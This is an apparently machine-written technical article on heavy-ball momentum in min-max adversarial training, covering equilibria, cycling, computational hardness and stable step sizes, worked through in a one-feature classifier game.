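# Heavy-ball momentum in min-max adversarial training: convergence to equilibrium, cycling and step sizes

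## Games, equilibria and heavy-ball momentum

Adversarial training is a method of making a machine-learning model harder to fool. A classifier that labels ordinary photographs correctly will often mislabel them after changes to their pixels that are too small to see. In adversarial training, the training program computes such changes against the current model, then adjusts the model to label the altered photographs correctly as well. Researchers often describe this as a game between a defender, which computes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and an attacker, which computes the alterations. Both players are parts of the same program.

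The mathematician Boris Polyak published heavy-ball momentum in 1964. Gradient descent minimises a function by taking repeated small steps downhill, and heavy-ball momentum adds to each step a fraction of the previous one. This speeds up ordinary minimisation a great deal, and most neural-network training uses it or a relative, such as the Adam optimiser. But in a game where one player steps downhill and the other steps uphill on the same function, the pair can circle the solution instead of reaching it, and momentum can widen the circles.

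### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training in the form that most later work uses:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The loss L measures how badly the model with weights θ does on an input x with correct label y. S is the set of perturbations δ that the attacker may add to x. Usually S contains every perturbation that changes each pixel by at most a fixed amount, called the attack budget. The inner maximum is the worst loss the attacker can cause within this budget, and E averages it over the data. The defender looks for the weights that minimize this average.

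Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly moves every pixel a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls any pixel that has exceeded the budget back to the limit. They then take an ordinary training step on the perturbed input. Against the strongest attacks they tried, the trained networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on a harder set of small colour photographs.

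### A classifier with one feature

A real network has millions of weights, which makes it hard to see how the two players' steps interact, so most of what follows uses a much smaller game.

Suppose the data fall into two classes, and the classifier sees a single feature. The feature averages m = 0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other. The classifier multiplies the feature by a weight w and predicts the class from the sign of the result. The attacker can shift the first class's average by δ, with |δ| ≤ 0.5, and shifts the other class by the mirror image. The loss is

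f(w, δ) = ρw²/2 − w(m + δ).

The first term is a ridge penalty of strength ρ, which keeps the weight from growing without limit. The second term falls as the classifier puts more weight on a feature that still points to the right class. With no attacker (δ = 0), the best weight is m/ρ, so w = 1 if ρ = 0.2.

This game simplifies one with many features that Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) analysed in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. They call a feature non-robust when the attack budget is at least as large as the feature's mean, as it is here (0.5 against 0.2), because the attacker can then push the mean past zero and make the feature point to the wrong class. Their loss is the hinge loss, which is zero for examples that the classifier gets right by a wide enough margin and rises linearly for the rest. As long as no example is beyond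 the margin, the hinge loss averages to 1 − w(m + δ). The small game keeps the linear term and drops the constant. This loses nothing when the feature has a limited range and w is close to zero, which is where the behaviour of interest occurs.

### Equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only its own. If this holds only for small changes, the equilibrium is local. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) uses local equilibria because gradient methods cannot realistically find global ones in games between neural networks.

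In the one-feature game the slope of f in the defender's direction is ρw − (m + δ), and in the attacker's direction it is −w. Both vanish at w = 0, δ = −0.2. To check that this is an equilibrium, hold δ at −0.2. The loss becomes ρw²/2, and the defender can do no better than w = 0. Now hold w at 0 instead. The loss is zero whatever δ is, so the attacker has nothing to gain either. (No other pair qualifies: any nonzero w sends the attacker to one end of its range, where the defender would do better with a weight of the opposite sign.)

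So at equilibrium the attacker has shifted the feature's average to zero, which makes the feature useless to the classifier, and the classifier ignores it. Balcan and colleagues prove the same for their larger game, where every equilibrium gives every non-robust feature zero weight. The attacker stops at −0.2 even though its budget is 0.5. Once the defender ignores the feature, the attacker is indifferent between all its options, but only −0.2 leaves the defender no reason to change strategy. Little keeps the players at an equilibrium like this one, because the attacker loses nothing by leaving it.

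The one-feature game is zero-sum because the defender minimises f and the attacker minimises −f, so one player's loss is the other's gain. In a general-sum game, the players' losses need not add up to zero. Adversarial training is usually described as zero-sum, though *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) includes an argument for a non-zero-sum formulation. Some recent systems are general-sum by design. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), the attacker and defender are both language models, and each trains on its own loss.

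That attacker is also persistent, meaning that its perturbation, weights or momentum carry over from one training step to the next. A standard PGD attack starts afresh on each batch of data. The attacker in the one-feature game, as set up here, is persistent because it holds a current value of δ and adjusts it by small steps.

### Pull and rotation

To study both players' steps at once, write their choices as one vector z = (w, δ), and stack each player's gradient of its own loss with respect to its own variables. The result is the pseudo-gradient F. Since the attacker minimises −f, its entry has the sign flipped:

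F(w, δ) = (ρw − m − δ, w).

The name comes from control theory, where Bianchi and Grammatico (2020) use it in *Fully distributed Nash equilibrium seeking over time-varying communication networks*. Letcher and colleagues call the same object the simultaneous gradient, and other machine-learning papers call it the gradient vector field.

The game Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of F. For the one-feature game it is the same everywhere:

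J = [[ρ, −1], [1, 0]].

The diagonal entries tell how each player's gradient changes as that player moves. The defender has curvature ρ from the ridge penalty, and the attacker has none. The off-diagonal entries are the coupling, that is, how strongly one player's gradient changes when the other player moves. In an ordinary minimisation the corresponding matrix is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real numbers. In a zero-sum game the off-diagonal entries have opposite signs, and the eigenvalues can be complex. Here they solve λ² − ρλ + 1 = 0, which for ρ below 2 gives

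λ = ρ/2 ± i√(1 − ρ²/4).

For a pair of eigenvalues a ± ib, the real part a is the strength of the pull towards the equilibrium, and b is the speed of rotation around it.

The rotation is easiest to see with the ridge penalty switched off (ρ = 0) and with infinitely small steps. Start at w = 0, δ = 0. The feature is useful, so w rises. When w is positive, the attacker gains by lowering δ. Once δ falls below −0.2, the feature points to the wrong class, so w falls too and eventually becomes negative. The attacker then gains by raising δ, and the pair returns to its starting point. The path is a circle of radius 0.2 around the equilibrium, and it stays strictly within the attacker's budget. Letcher and colleagues explain such circles by a conservation law, like the conservation of energy in a frictionless mechanical system. In this game the conserved quantity is the squared distance from the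 equilibrium, w² + (δ + 0.2)².

Cycling is bounded motion around an equilibrium that never settles, as on this circle. An outward spiral is divergence, a different failure.

With ρ = 0.2 the eigenvalues are about 0.1 ± 0.995i, so the circle becomes an inward spiral, and each full turn shrinks the distance to the equilibrium to about 53% of its previous value. This happens even though the attacker still has no damping of its own. *A Low-Rank Symplectic Gradient Adjustment Method for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2025) splits the Jacobian into a symmetric part, which sets how fast motion near the equilibrium loses energy, and an antisymmetric part, which only rotates it. Here the symmetric part damps only w, but the rotation keeps turning errors in δ into errors in w, where the ridge penalty can shrink them. The two players therefore share the damping, at ρ/2 each.

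Convergence theorems usually ask for more than a favourable pair of eigenvalues, and their conditions come in standard terms. Shugart, Wang and Altschuler (2026), in *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization*, give the usual definitions:

- A function is L-smooth if its gradient never changes by more than L times the distance moved.
- A function is μ-strongly convex if it stays convex after one subtracts (μ/2)‖z‖² from it. Informally, it curves upward at least as sharply as that parabola. A strongly concave function is a strongly convex one upside down.

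Strong monotonicity carries strong convexity over to games. As Zhang (2021), in *Differentiable Games*, states it, F is strongly monotone if, for some μ above zero and any two points z and z',

(F(z) − F(z'))·(z − z') ≥ μ‖z − z'‖².

The condition number is κ = L/μ, where L is now the Lipschitz constant of F, the most that F can change per unit of distance. A large κ generally means slow convergence.

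The one-feature game is monotone but not strongly monotone, because the left-hand side of the inequality is ρ(w − w')², which is zero for two points that differ only in δ. So μ is zero and κ is infinite. A theorem that assumes strong monotonicity does not cover even this small game, although its eigenvalues have a positive real part and the continuous path spirals in to the equilibrium.

### Momentum in a valley and in a game

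The simplest method for such a game is gradient descent-ascent, in which the defender takes a gradient step to decrease f and the attacker takes one to increase it. In terms of F, the update is z(t+1) = z(t) − ηF(z(t)), where η is the step size. These updates are simultaneous because both players' steps are computed at the same point, z(t). With alternating updates, the defender moves first, and the attacker's step uses w(t+1) instead of w(t).

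Heavy-ball momentum adds one term:

z(t+1) = z(t) − ηF(z(t)) + β(z(t) − z(t−1)),

with β between −1 and 1. Gradient descent-ascent is the case β = 0.

In ordinary minimisation, where F is the gradient of one function, a positive β helps when the loss is shaped like a long valley with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently towards the minimum. Plain gradient descent has to take short steps to avoid bouncing up the sides, so it moves slowly along the floor. With heavy-ball momentum, the pushes from the two sides alternate in direction and largely cancel, while the pushes along the floor all point the same way and add up. Under a constant slope, the steps grow to 1/(1 − β) times their original length, which is ten times for β = 0.9.

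Distill's *Why Momentum Really Works* analyzes momentum exactly for quadratic losses, where it behaves like a weight on a spring with friction. Too much momentum makes the weight oscillate, and too little makes it return to rest slowly. With the best settings, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) in the long run, where κ is the condition number, and momentum replaces κ with √κ. For κ = 100, cutting the error tenfold takes about 115 steps without momentum and about 12 with it. Momentum close to 1 also nearly doubles the largest step size that still converges.

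Software usually implements the update with a velocity v. PyTorch's *SGD* documentation gives the steps as v(t+1) = βv(t) + F(z(t)), then z(t+1) = z(t) − ηv(t+1). The previous move was −ηv(t), so if η is constant, substituting it gives exactly the heavy-ball update. If η changes between steps, the part carried over from the previous move is rescaled too. According to a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Learning rate applied twice for momentum when using SGD*, this is deliberate, because it keeps the whole step proportional to the current step size. This matters when checking a run against the theory, because a sudden cut in η also shrinks the momentum term for one step.

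In a game the valley picture stops being a guide. On the circular path above, the direction of F turns steadily, and the last move points along a tangent, slightly away from the centre. Repeating part of that move throws the pair outward. Subtracting part of it pulls the pair back in. This is negative momentum, heavy-ball momentum with β below zero, and Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2019), in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*, liken it to friction that damps the oscillation. (The check in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.sgd* rejects any momentum below zero, so trying it there means writing the update by hand.)

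The reversal also occurs when the dynamics are not purely circular. In *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games*, Feng, Fujii and colleagues (2025) studied games in which the coupling outweighs each player's own curvature. They found that a smaller β allows convergence over a wider range of step sizes, the opposite of what happens in minimisation. Feng, Ou and Wang (2026) found a similar reversal for Adam in *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games*. Negative momentum is not always the better choice, however, because in the 2025 analysis a positive β gives the fastest local convergence when the steps are small.

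For the one-feature game with simultaneous updates, the heavy-ball iteration is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η(ρw(t) − 0.2 − δ(t)) + β(w(t) − w(t−1))

δ(t+1) = δ(t) − ηw(t) + β(δ(t) − δ(t−1)),

with δ cut back to the range from −0.5 to 0.5 whenever it steps outside. The inward spiral belonged to infinitely small steps, and real steps have a size, which in a game has a limit of its own. For which η and β, then, do these iterates reach w = 0, δ = −0.2? And is the Jacobian of a real network under attack anything like [[ρ, −1], [1, 0]]?

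## Working out which game a training run plays and what equilibrium it has

The heavy-ball iteration for the one-feature game needs four numbers at every step, the current and previous values of w and of δ. A real training run has the same form only if something on the attacker's side carries over from one step to the next. One can check this by imagining that the run is stopped and restarted from a saved file. Apart from random seeds and the order of the data, the state of the game is whatever the file must contain for the run to continue as it would have without the stop.

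### What each player carries over

In the standard method of Mądry and colleagues, PGD starts afresh on each minibatch (the small set of examples used in one training step), so the file contains the defender's weights θ and their velocity, but nothing from the attacker. Some versions of PGD also use momentum, but it restarts from zero at the next minibatch and is only used to calculate one perturbation.

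With a fresh attack like this, the perturbation is a function of the current weights, δ = A(θ), and the update is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t), x + A(θ(t)), y) + β(θ(t) − θ(t−1)),

where the gradient treats the perturbation as fixed. There is no term in δ(t) − δ(t−1), and nothing sensible to put there, since the previous perturbation belonged to other images. Momentum acts on the defender alone. If the attack finds the true maximum, the run is an ordinary heavy-ball minimisation of the worst-case loss

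Φ(θ) = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

There is no rotation wherever Φ has continuous second derivatives, as in any ordinary minimisation. The run can still oscillate, for example in the one-feature game, where Φ = ρw²/2 − 0.2w + 0.5|w| has a sharp corner at its minimum. However, theorems about momentum in two-player games do not apply to this run.

When the perturbation δ carries over from one weight update to the next, the evolving state is the pair z = (θ, δ), and the coupling between the players can make it rotate. A checkpoint must then include δ as well as the weights θ. This is the case in "free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019 to save computation by getting both players' gradients from the same pass through the network. It repeats each minibatch several times, updates the weights and the perturbation together each time, and starts the next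 minibatch from the last perturbation. A universal perturbation is a simpler case, in which the attacker keeps a single δ, adds it to every image, and improves it as training goes on.

The heavy-ball formula fits free training less closely than it fits universal perturbations. In free training, the attacker normally moves each pixel by a fixed amount according to the sign of the gradient and has no velocity, so the defender has momentum β and the attacker has zero momentum. The attacker also starts each new minibatch from a perturbation computed for different images, so the game changes with every minibatch. A universal perturbation is trained on the same average loss throughout. The attacker in the one-feature game is close to a universal perturbation because it uses a single shift, mirrored across the two classes.

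The attacker can also be a trained network. *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) treats the attack as a function that takes an image and its label and returns a perturbation within the budget. The paper proves that, under smoothness conditions, the best such function is piecewise smooth and a neural network can approximate it arbitrarily closely. After training, the attack network can perturb a new image without access to the defender's gradients. The saved file must now include both networks' weights and both velocities, which makes this the fullest case of two-player heavy-ball dynamics. Language-model attackers have the same structure. The attacker's variables are now the weights φ of its network instead of the pixel shifts δ. A loss that is concave in δ will usually not be concave in φ, so an assumption checked for the perturbation has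 to be checked again for the weights. The paper also proves convergence rates for adversarial training, but these describe how the loss improves as the amount of data grows and do not show that the two networks' updates converge.

### Pure and mixed equilibria

A training run with a persistent attacker has two players, but there may be no equilibrium for them to reach. In a pure equilibrium each player settles on a single choice, while in a mixed equilibrium the players choose at random with fixed probabilities.

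Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, looked for pure equilibria between a deterministic two-class classifier and an attacker that can move each example by at most a fixed distance. The attacker's payoff is the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong. With no further restriction on the attacker, an equilibrium can exist, though they call it trivial. For example, the two classes might form bell curves on either side of a boundary. The attacker moves every example towards the boundary by the full distance allowed, even those it cannot push across. Both curves shift inwards by the same amount, the best boundary stays where it was, and neither player can do better.

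Pinot and colleagues then gave the attacker a small penalty, based on either the share of examples it moves or the average distance it moves them. With either penalty, no pure equilibrium exists. The penalty makes the attacker move only the examples that it can get to the boundary or across it. This empties the strip just on the positive side of the boundary of positive examples, so even a few negative ones there form a majority, and the defender gains by relabelling the strip. But relabelling moves the boundary, and the attack was worth the penalty only against the old boundary.

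Standard adversarial training puts no such penalty on the attacker, and Balcan and colleagues give this as the reason their linear game can have a pure equilibrium when the game of Pinot and colleagues has none. But a penalty alone does not rule out a pure equilibrium. If the attacker in the one-feature game incurs a penalty of 0.1|δ|, there is still one at w = 0.1 and δ = −0.18. At that weight, each unit of downward shift gains the attacker 0.1 and adds 0.1 to its penalty, so it is indifferent, and against a shift of −0.18 the defender's best weight is (0.2 − 0.18)/0.2 = 0.1. This equilibrium survives because the loss is convex in w and concave in δ. An error count is neither convex in w nor concave in δ, because it jumps whenever an example crosses the boundary. Whether a pure equilibrium exists therefore depends on both the attacker's penalty and the form of the loss, and a non-existence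 theorem for one combination gives little information about another.

Randomising restores equilibria. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. Half of the data has the label −1 and sits at 0. The other half has the label +1 and is split equally between the points −1 and 1. The attacker can move any example by up to 1. One classifier answers +1 only to the left of −1/2, and another answers +1 only to the right of 1/2. Each misclassifies a quarter of the clean data and all of it under attack. If the defender instead tosses a coin to choose between them for each input, the attacker can still ruin every +1 example by moving it to 0, where both classifiers answer −1. But moving a −1 example in either direction fools only one of the two classifiers, so the error rate under attack drops from 1 to 3/4.

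The attacker has to randomise as well. If it always moved the examples from 0 to 1, the defender would stick to the first classifier and cut the error rate to 1/2. When the attacker also tosses a coin, neither side can gain by changing its strategy.

Meunier and colleagues prove a general version for an attacker that incurs no penalty and may move each example at random within a fixed distance. The loss must be non-negative, bounded and upper semi-continuous in the example, meaning that it may jump up at a point but not down. (The usual count of errors qualifies if the network's output is continuous.) Under these conditions, the value of the game is the same whichever player commits first. Mixed equilibria therefore exist to any desired accuracy, and an exact one exists if some distribution over classifiers attains the defender's lowest possible risk. The theorem applies to cross-entropy,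 the loss most classifiers train on, only if the weights and inputs are restricted, because cross-entropy has no upper bound when the weights can grow freely.

A mixed equilibrium is a probability distribution over classifiers, but a heavy-ball run has only one set of weights at a time, so it cannot converge to a mixture of two networks. Meunier and colleagues instead train several classifiers and adjust the probability of each. General-purpose solvers for mixed equilibria have been of little help so far. According to *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023), those available at the time assumed that a player's choices were unconstrained or lay on a manifold, and an attack budget violates that assumption.

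### Who moves first

None of this is a problem for someone who runs a fresh attack, because the defender is then minimising Φ, which can have a minimum whether or not the game has a pure equilibrium. In a min-max problem, the defender moves first and the attacker responds after seeing that move, whereas the definition of a Nash equilibrium has no order of play.

In the one-feature game, the loss is 0 whichever player goes first. If the defender goes first, it picks w = 0. If the attacker goes first, it picks δ = −0.2. Because the attacker is indifferent once w = 0, the pair (0, 0.5) also solves the min-max problem, though it is not a Nash equilibrium.

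The gap widens when the loss is not convex in w. Take

f(w, δ) = −w² + 4wδ − δ².

For a given w, the attacker's best reply is δ = 2w, which makes the loss 3w². A defender that expects this reply picks w = 0, so (0, 0) is the min-max solution. But it is not a Nash equilibrium, because with δ fixed at 0 the loss is −w², which the defender can lower by moving w in either direction. A Nash equilibrium would need both slopes to be zero, which happens only at (0, 0), so the game has none.

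Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan defined a local version of the min-max solution in 2020, called local minimax. At a local minimax point the attacker cannot raise the loss by a small move. The defender may be able to lower it, but only until the attacker makes its best nearby reply, after which the loss is no lower than before. With one variable per player, a point where both slopes vanish is a local minimax point if

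f_δδ < 0 and f_ww − (f_wδ)²/f_δδ > 0,

where the subscripts stand for second derivatives. A Nash equilibrium needs the defender's own curvature f_ww to be at least zero. The local minimax condition adds to that curvature the effect of the attacker's reply. Here f_ww is −2, which fails the Nash test, but the second expression comes to −2 + 16/2 = 6.

A persistent attacker reaches such a point only if it is quick enough. With equal and very small steps, the game Jacobian at (0, 0) is [[−2, 4], [−4, 2]]. Its eigenvalues are ±3.46i, so the attacker and defender circle the point forever. If the attacker's step is τ times the defender's, the second row is multiplied by τ. The eigenvalues then have a positive real part whenever τ is above 1, so the two converge. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan proved more generally that, as the attacker's speed advantage grows without limit, the points that attract gradient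 descent-ascent become the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. A fresh attack behaves like this limit because the attacker finishes its reply before the defender moves.

### Stable points that are not equilibria

Gradient methods can also settle somewhere that is no use to the defender. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, start with good news for zero-sum games. If both slopes vanish at a point, and each player's own loss curves strictly upward there in its own variables, then the point is a local Nash equilibrium and it attracts gradient play with small steps. The converse fails. Their counterexample is the family of games

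f(w, δ) = (a/2)w² + bwδ + (c/2)δ², with a > c > 0 and b² > ac.

With a = 2, b = 2 and c = 1, the Jacobian is [[2, 2], [−2, −1]]. Its eigenvalues are 0.5 ± 1.32i, so (w, δ) spirals in to (0, 0). But with w held at 0, the loss is δ²/2, which is smallest at δ = 0. That is the worst choice of δ for the attacker, who could raise the loss by moving in either direction.

δ stays at zero because the defender keeps pushing it back. If δ rises slightly above zero, the defender's best reply is w = −δ. Once w gets near that value, the attacker's slope, 2w + δ, turns negative, so δ falls again. If the attacker commits first and the defender replies, the loss is −δ²/2, and the attacker's best choice is zero. So (0, 0) solves the game with the order of play reversed. It is a defence against an attacker that commits first, but adversarial training is supposed to prepare for an attacker that responds to the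 defender.

With the defender frozen at w = 0, moving δ slightly and letting it climb raises the loss from 0 to 0.125 at the edge of a budget of 0.5. A run with a carried-over perturbation would still look successful, because the loss against the current δ is low and steady. δ has to be moved first because the attacker's slope is exactly zero at the resting point. Running a few fresh attacks from randomly displaced starting points is therefore a test that takes little compute for any persistent attacker that seems to have converged.

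Changing the momentum does not remove these points. The momentum term is zero when the pair is at rest, so the resting points are the zeros of F for every β, and each point with eigenvalues like those above still attracts if the steps are small enough. Changing the relative step sizes can help. In this example, with very small steps, the point stops attracting once the attacker's step is more than twice the defender's. But as the previous game showed, this does not solve the problem if the aim is specifically a Nash equilibrium.

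Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019), in *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)*, found that three modified gradient methods, including one with separate speeds for the two players, can converge to non-Nash points. They trace the problem to the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian, which causes rotation and can make a point stable even when one player's own curvature has the wrong sign. They add a correction to F that cancels this part near a resting point, so that only local Nash equilibria with strict curvature attract. They tested the method on a toy game with three Nash equilibria and one false one, and on a small generative network, so there is little evidence of how it behaves at the size of a modern classifier. It would also avoid the local minimax point in the previous game, even though a defender might well want to reach that point.

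### How hard equilibria are to find

For general losses, no method can find an equilibrium from every starting point in a reasonable time, even when one exists. Most of the proof dates from 2026.

The results concern first-order stationary points, where neither player has an allowed direction that improves its loss at more than a tiny rate ε. This condition is weak enough that the false equilibrium of the last example meets it. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) proved that finding an approximate local min-max point is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. The hardest problems in the class include finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player general-sum game with finitely many moves. The proof, however, needed constraints that make one player's choice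 limit the other's. An attack budget is not such a constraint, because the pixels can move by the same amount whatever the weights are.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that finding an approximate stationary point stays PPAD-hard when each player has a separate set of choices, even if that set is a box. Earlier hardness proofs for equilibria made one player imitate the other. This does not work in a zero-sum game, because if one player gains by staying close, the other gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead built a game from two problems already known to be PPAD-hard, so that every approximate stationary point yields a solution to one of them.

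That leaves open the possibility that PPAD problems are easy. In *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) proved a lower bound that holds even if they are, for methods that only evaluate the loss and its gradient, as heavy-ball does. In the worst case, any such method needs a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with the number of variables d, even when ε shrinks only like a power of 1/d. For ordinary minimisation, about 1/ε² evaluations are enough.

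Quadratic losses are enough for PPAD-hardness, as Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, and Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, independently showed. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, studied games with only one number per player and smooth losses that are not single polynomials. They proved hardness for CLS, a smaller class inside PPAD, and showed that any deterministic method needs on the order of 1/√ε evaluations. This bound is mild in practice, on the order of a thousand evaluations when ε is one in a million. The severe results need many variables, which neural networks have.

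In the large class of games where the loss is concave in the attacker's variables, the time needed to find a suitable local solution grows only polynomially in d and 1/ε, even when the loss is not convex in the weights. That solution is usually an approximately stationary point of Φ.

Even in this easier class, a different obstacle remains. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) constructs a quadratic zero-sum game in which each player picks three numbers between 0 and 1, and one player's best reply is to copy the other. The first-order equilibria form a closed loop along six edges of a cube, plus an isolated point at its centre. No continuous update rule can leave every equilibrium where it is and eventually bring all starting points close to the full set of equilibria. Such a rule would have to tear the solid box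 of starting points, because the box has no hole and the loop has one. The argument covers heavy-ball momentum as long as the velocity stays bounded, and it still holds after small changes to the game.

Soleymani and colleagues note that the hardness result does not cover randomised methods, which would include training on random minibatches, or methods that aim for one selected equilibrium. The hardness theorems also concern worst cases, and nobody has shown that image classifiers under attack resemble the games in the proofs. Even so, a convergence theorem for momentum has to assume either extra structure, such as strong monotonicity, or a starting point close to the solution.

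The table matches each kind of run with the solution to look for and the kind of analysis that can support it.

| Arrangement | State carried over | Solution concept | Analysis that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh attack for every minibatch | Defender's weights and velocity | Local minimum of the worst-case loss Φ; no Nash equilibrium needed | Heavy-ball minimisation of one function, allowing for corners and inexact attacks |
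| "Free" training | The same, plus the latest perturbation | Local Nash or local minimax, while the minibatch stays the same | Two-player dynamics with momentum for the defender only; the game shifts with each minibatch |
| Universal perturbation | The same, plus one δ and its velocity, if any | Local Nash, or local minimax if the attacker is faster; test for false equilibria | Two-player heavy-ball dynamics, with the Jacobian taken in θ and δ |
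| Attack network | Weights and velocities of both networks | As for a universal perturbation, but in the weights of both networks | Two-player heavy-ball dynamics, zero-sum or general-sum depending on the losses |

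## Setting the step size when both players update at once

There is an exact formula for the largest step size at which heavy-ball momentum still converges when the attacker is persistent, both players update from the same previous point, and the pair is close to an equilibrium. The formula requires only the eigenvalues of the game Jacobian, and deriving it takes little more than a quadratic equation.

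### From the Jacobian to an ellipse

Close to an equilibrium z*, the pseudo-gradient is almost linear, so F(z) ≈ J(z − z*), where J is the game Jacobian at z*. (In the one-feature game this is exact as long as δ stays inside its budget.) Write e(t) = z(t) − z* for the error after t steps. The heavy-ball update becomes

e(t+1) = (1 + β)e(t) − ηJe(t) − βe(t−1).

Now take an error that lies along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ = a + ib. Multiplying it by J is the same as multiplying it by λ, so the matrix drops out and only one number remains to follow. Look for solutions in which every step multiplies the error by the same factor q. Substituting q^t for the error and dividing by the common power of q gives

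q² − (1 + β − ηλ)q + β = 0.

Each eigenvalue has two such factors, because each new point depends on the two before it. The error shrinks to zero if every factor of every eigenvalue has modulus below 1. If even one has modulus above 1, almost any small error grows. Gidel and colleagues get the same factors by stacking z(t) and z(t−1) into one longer vector, so that each update depends only on the latest vector. A standard theorem then guarantees convergence from every starting point close enough to z*, provided all the factors have modulus below 1.

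Solving the quadratic for every candidate η and β would be tedious, and it is easier to look for the border between stable and unstable settings. On the border some factor has modulus exactly 1, so q = cos θ + i sin θ for some angle θ. Dividing the quadratic by q and rearranging gives

ηλ = 1 + β − q − β/q = (1 + β)(1 − cos θ) − i(1 − β) sin θ.

As θ goes from 0 to 2π, the right-hand side traces an ellipse in the complex plane. The ellipse is centred at 1 + β, with half-width 1 + β along the real axis and half-height 1 − β along the imaginary axis.

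The iteration is stable when ηλ lies inside the ellipse. The factors change continuously with ηλ, so they can cross modulus 1 only when ηλ crosses the ellipse. At the centre, the quadratic reduces to q² = −β, and both factors have modulus √|β|, which is below 1. Far outside, one factor is roughly −ηλ, so its modulus exceeds 1. *On the Suboptimality of Negative Momentum for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang and Wang, 2021) uses a more general form of this ellipse, which Niethammer and Varga published in 1983 in a study of methods for solving linear equations.

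The ellipse touches zero at its left tip. As η grows from zero, ηλ moves away from zero along a straight ray through λ. If a is positive the ray enters the ellipse at once, and the largest stable step is the one at which it leaves again. Being inside means

(ηa − 1 − β)²/(1 + β)² + η²b²/(1 − β)² < 1,

and solving for η gives

η_max = 2a(1 + β)(1 − β)² / [a²(1 − β)² + b²(1 + β)²].

Each eigenvalue has its own limit, and the smallest one binds.

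Two special cases serve as checks on the formula. When b = 0, there is no rotation, and the formula gives 2(1 + β)/a, the known limit for heavy-ball minimisation. When a = 0, it gives zero because the ray lies along the imaginary axis, which touches the ellipse only at its left tip, so no step size works, whatever the value of β.

That second case is the one-feature game without its ridge penalty, or any other bilinear game, where neither player's loss has curvature of its own. Gidel and colleagues proved that simultaneous updates diverge there for β down to −1/16. Zhang and Yu (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games*, covered the remaining values of β. They proved that the iterates never converge, even if the two players have different momentum.

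### The limits in the one-feature game

With ρ = 0.2 the eigenvalues are 0.1 ± 0.995i, so a = 0.1 and b = 0.995. The table gives the limit for several values of β. The last column gives the number of steps needed to cut the error tenfold in the long run, with the best η for that β.

| Momentum β | Largest η | Largest effective step η/(1 − β) | Steps to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.82 | 1.83 | 1.0 | 23 |
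| −0.5 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 150 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 460 |
| 0.5 | 0.034 | 0.067 | 1,400 |
| 0.9 | 0.0011 | 0.011 | 8,700 |

Plain gradient descent-ascent converges for any step below 0.2. Adding momentum with β = 0.9, a common value in ordinary training, requires a step nearly 190 times smaller to keep the run stable.

A step size above the limit, which would cause divergence in an unconstrained game, can cause cycling when the attacker has a budget. In this game, at η = 0.3 and β = 0, each step multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by about 1.015, so a run that starts at w = 0, δ = 0 spirals outward. After about 30 steps, δ reaches the edge of its budget at −0.5. From then on, clipping limits δ, the ridge penalty limits w, and the pair cycles indefinitely.

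Comparing limits on η alone understates the step that positive momentum allows, because positive momentum lengthens the steps under a steady gradient. The third column of the table therefore compares limits on the effective step, η/(1 − β). By this measure, β = 0.9 lowers the limit by a factor of 19 rather than 190. That is still a large reduction, and the order of the rows is the same.

The 19 has a simple origin. Write s for the effective step. When s is small, it follows from the continuous-time equations of Feng and colleagues that each step lowers the logarithm of the error by about

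as − ½s²(b² − a²)(1 + β)/(1 − β).

The first term is the pull towards the equilibrium. The second is an outward drift, which arises because the players take straight steps along a curved path. Momentum leaves the pull unchanged but multiplies the drift by (1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 3 for β = 0.5, 19 for β = 0.9 and a third for β = −0.5. So lowering β helps whenever b is larger than a and the effective step is fixed and small.

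This is consistent with the earlier finding of Feng and colleagues that positive momentum gives the fastest local convergence when steps are small, because they hold η constant, so raising β also lengthens the effective step. Their theorem covers η up to a/[2(b² − a²)], about 0.051 in this game. Gidel and colleagues have a separate test for whether a slightly negative β speeds up convergence, which gives a crossover at 0.050.

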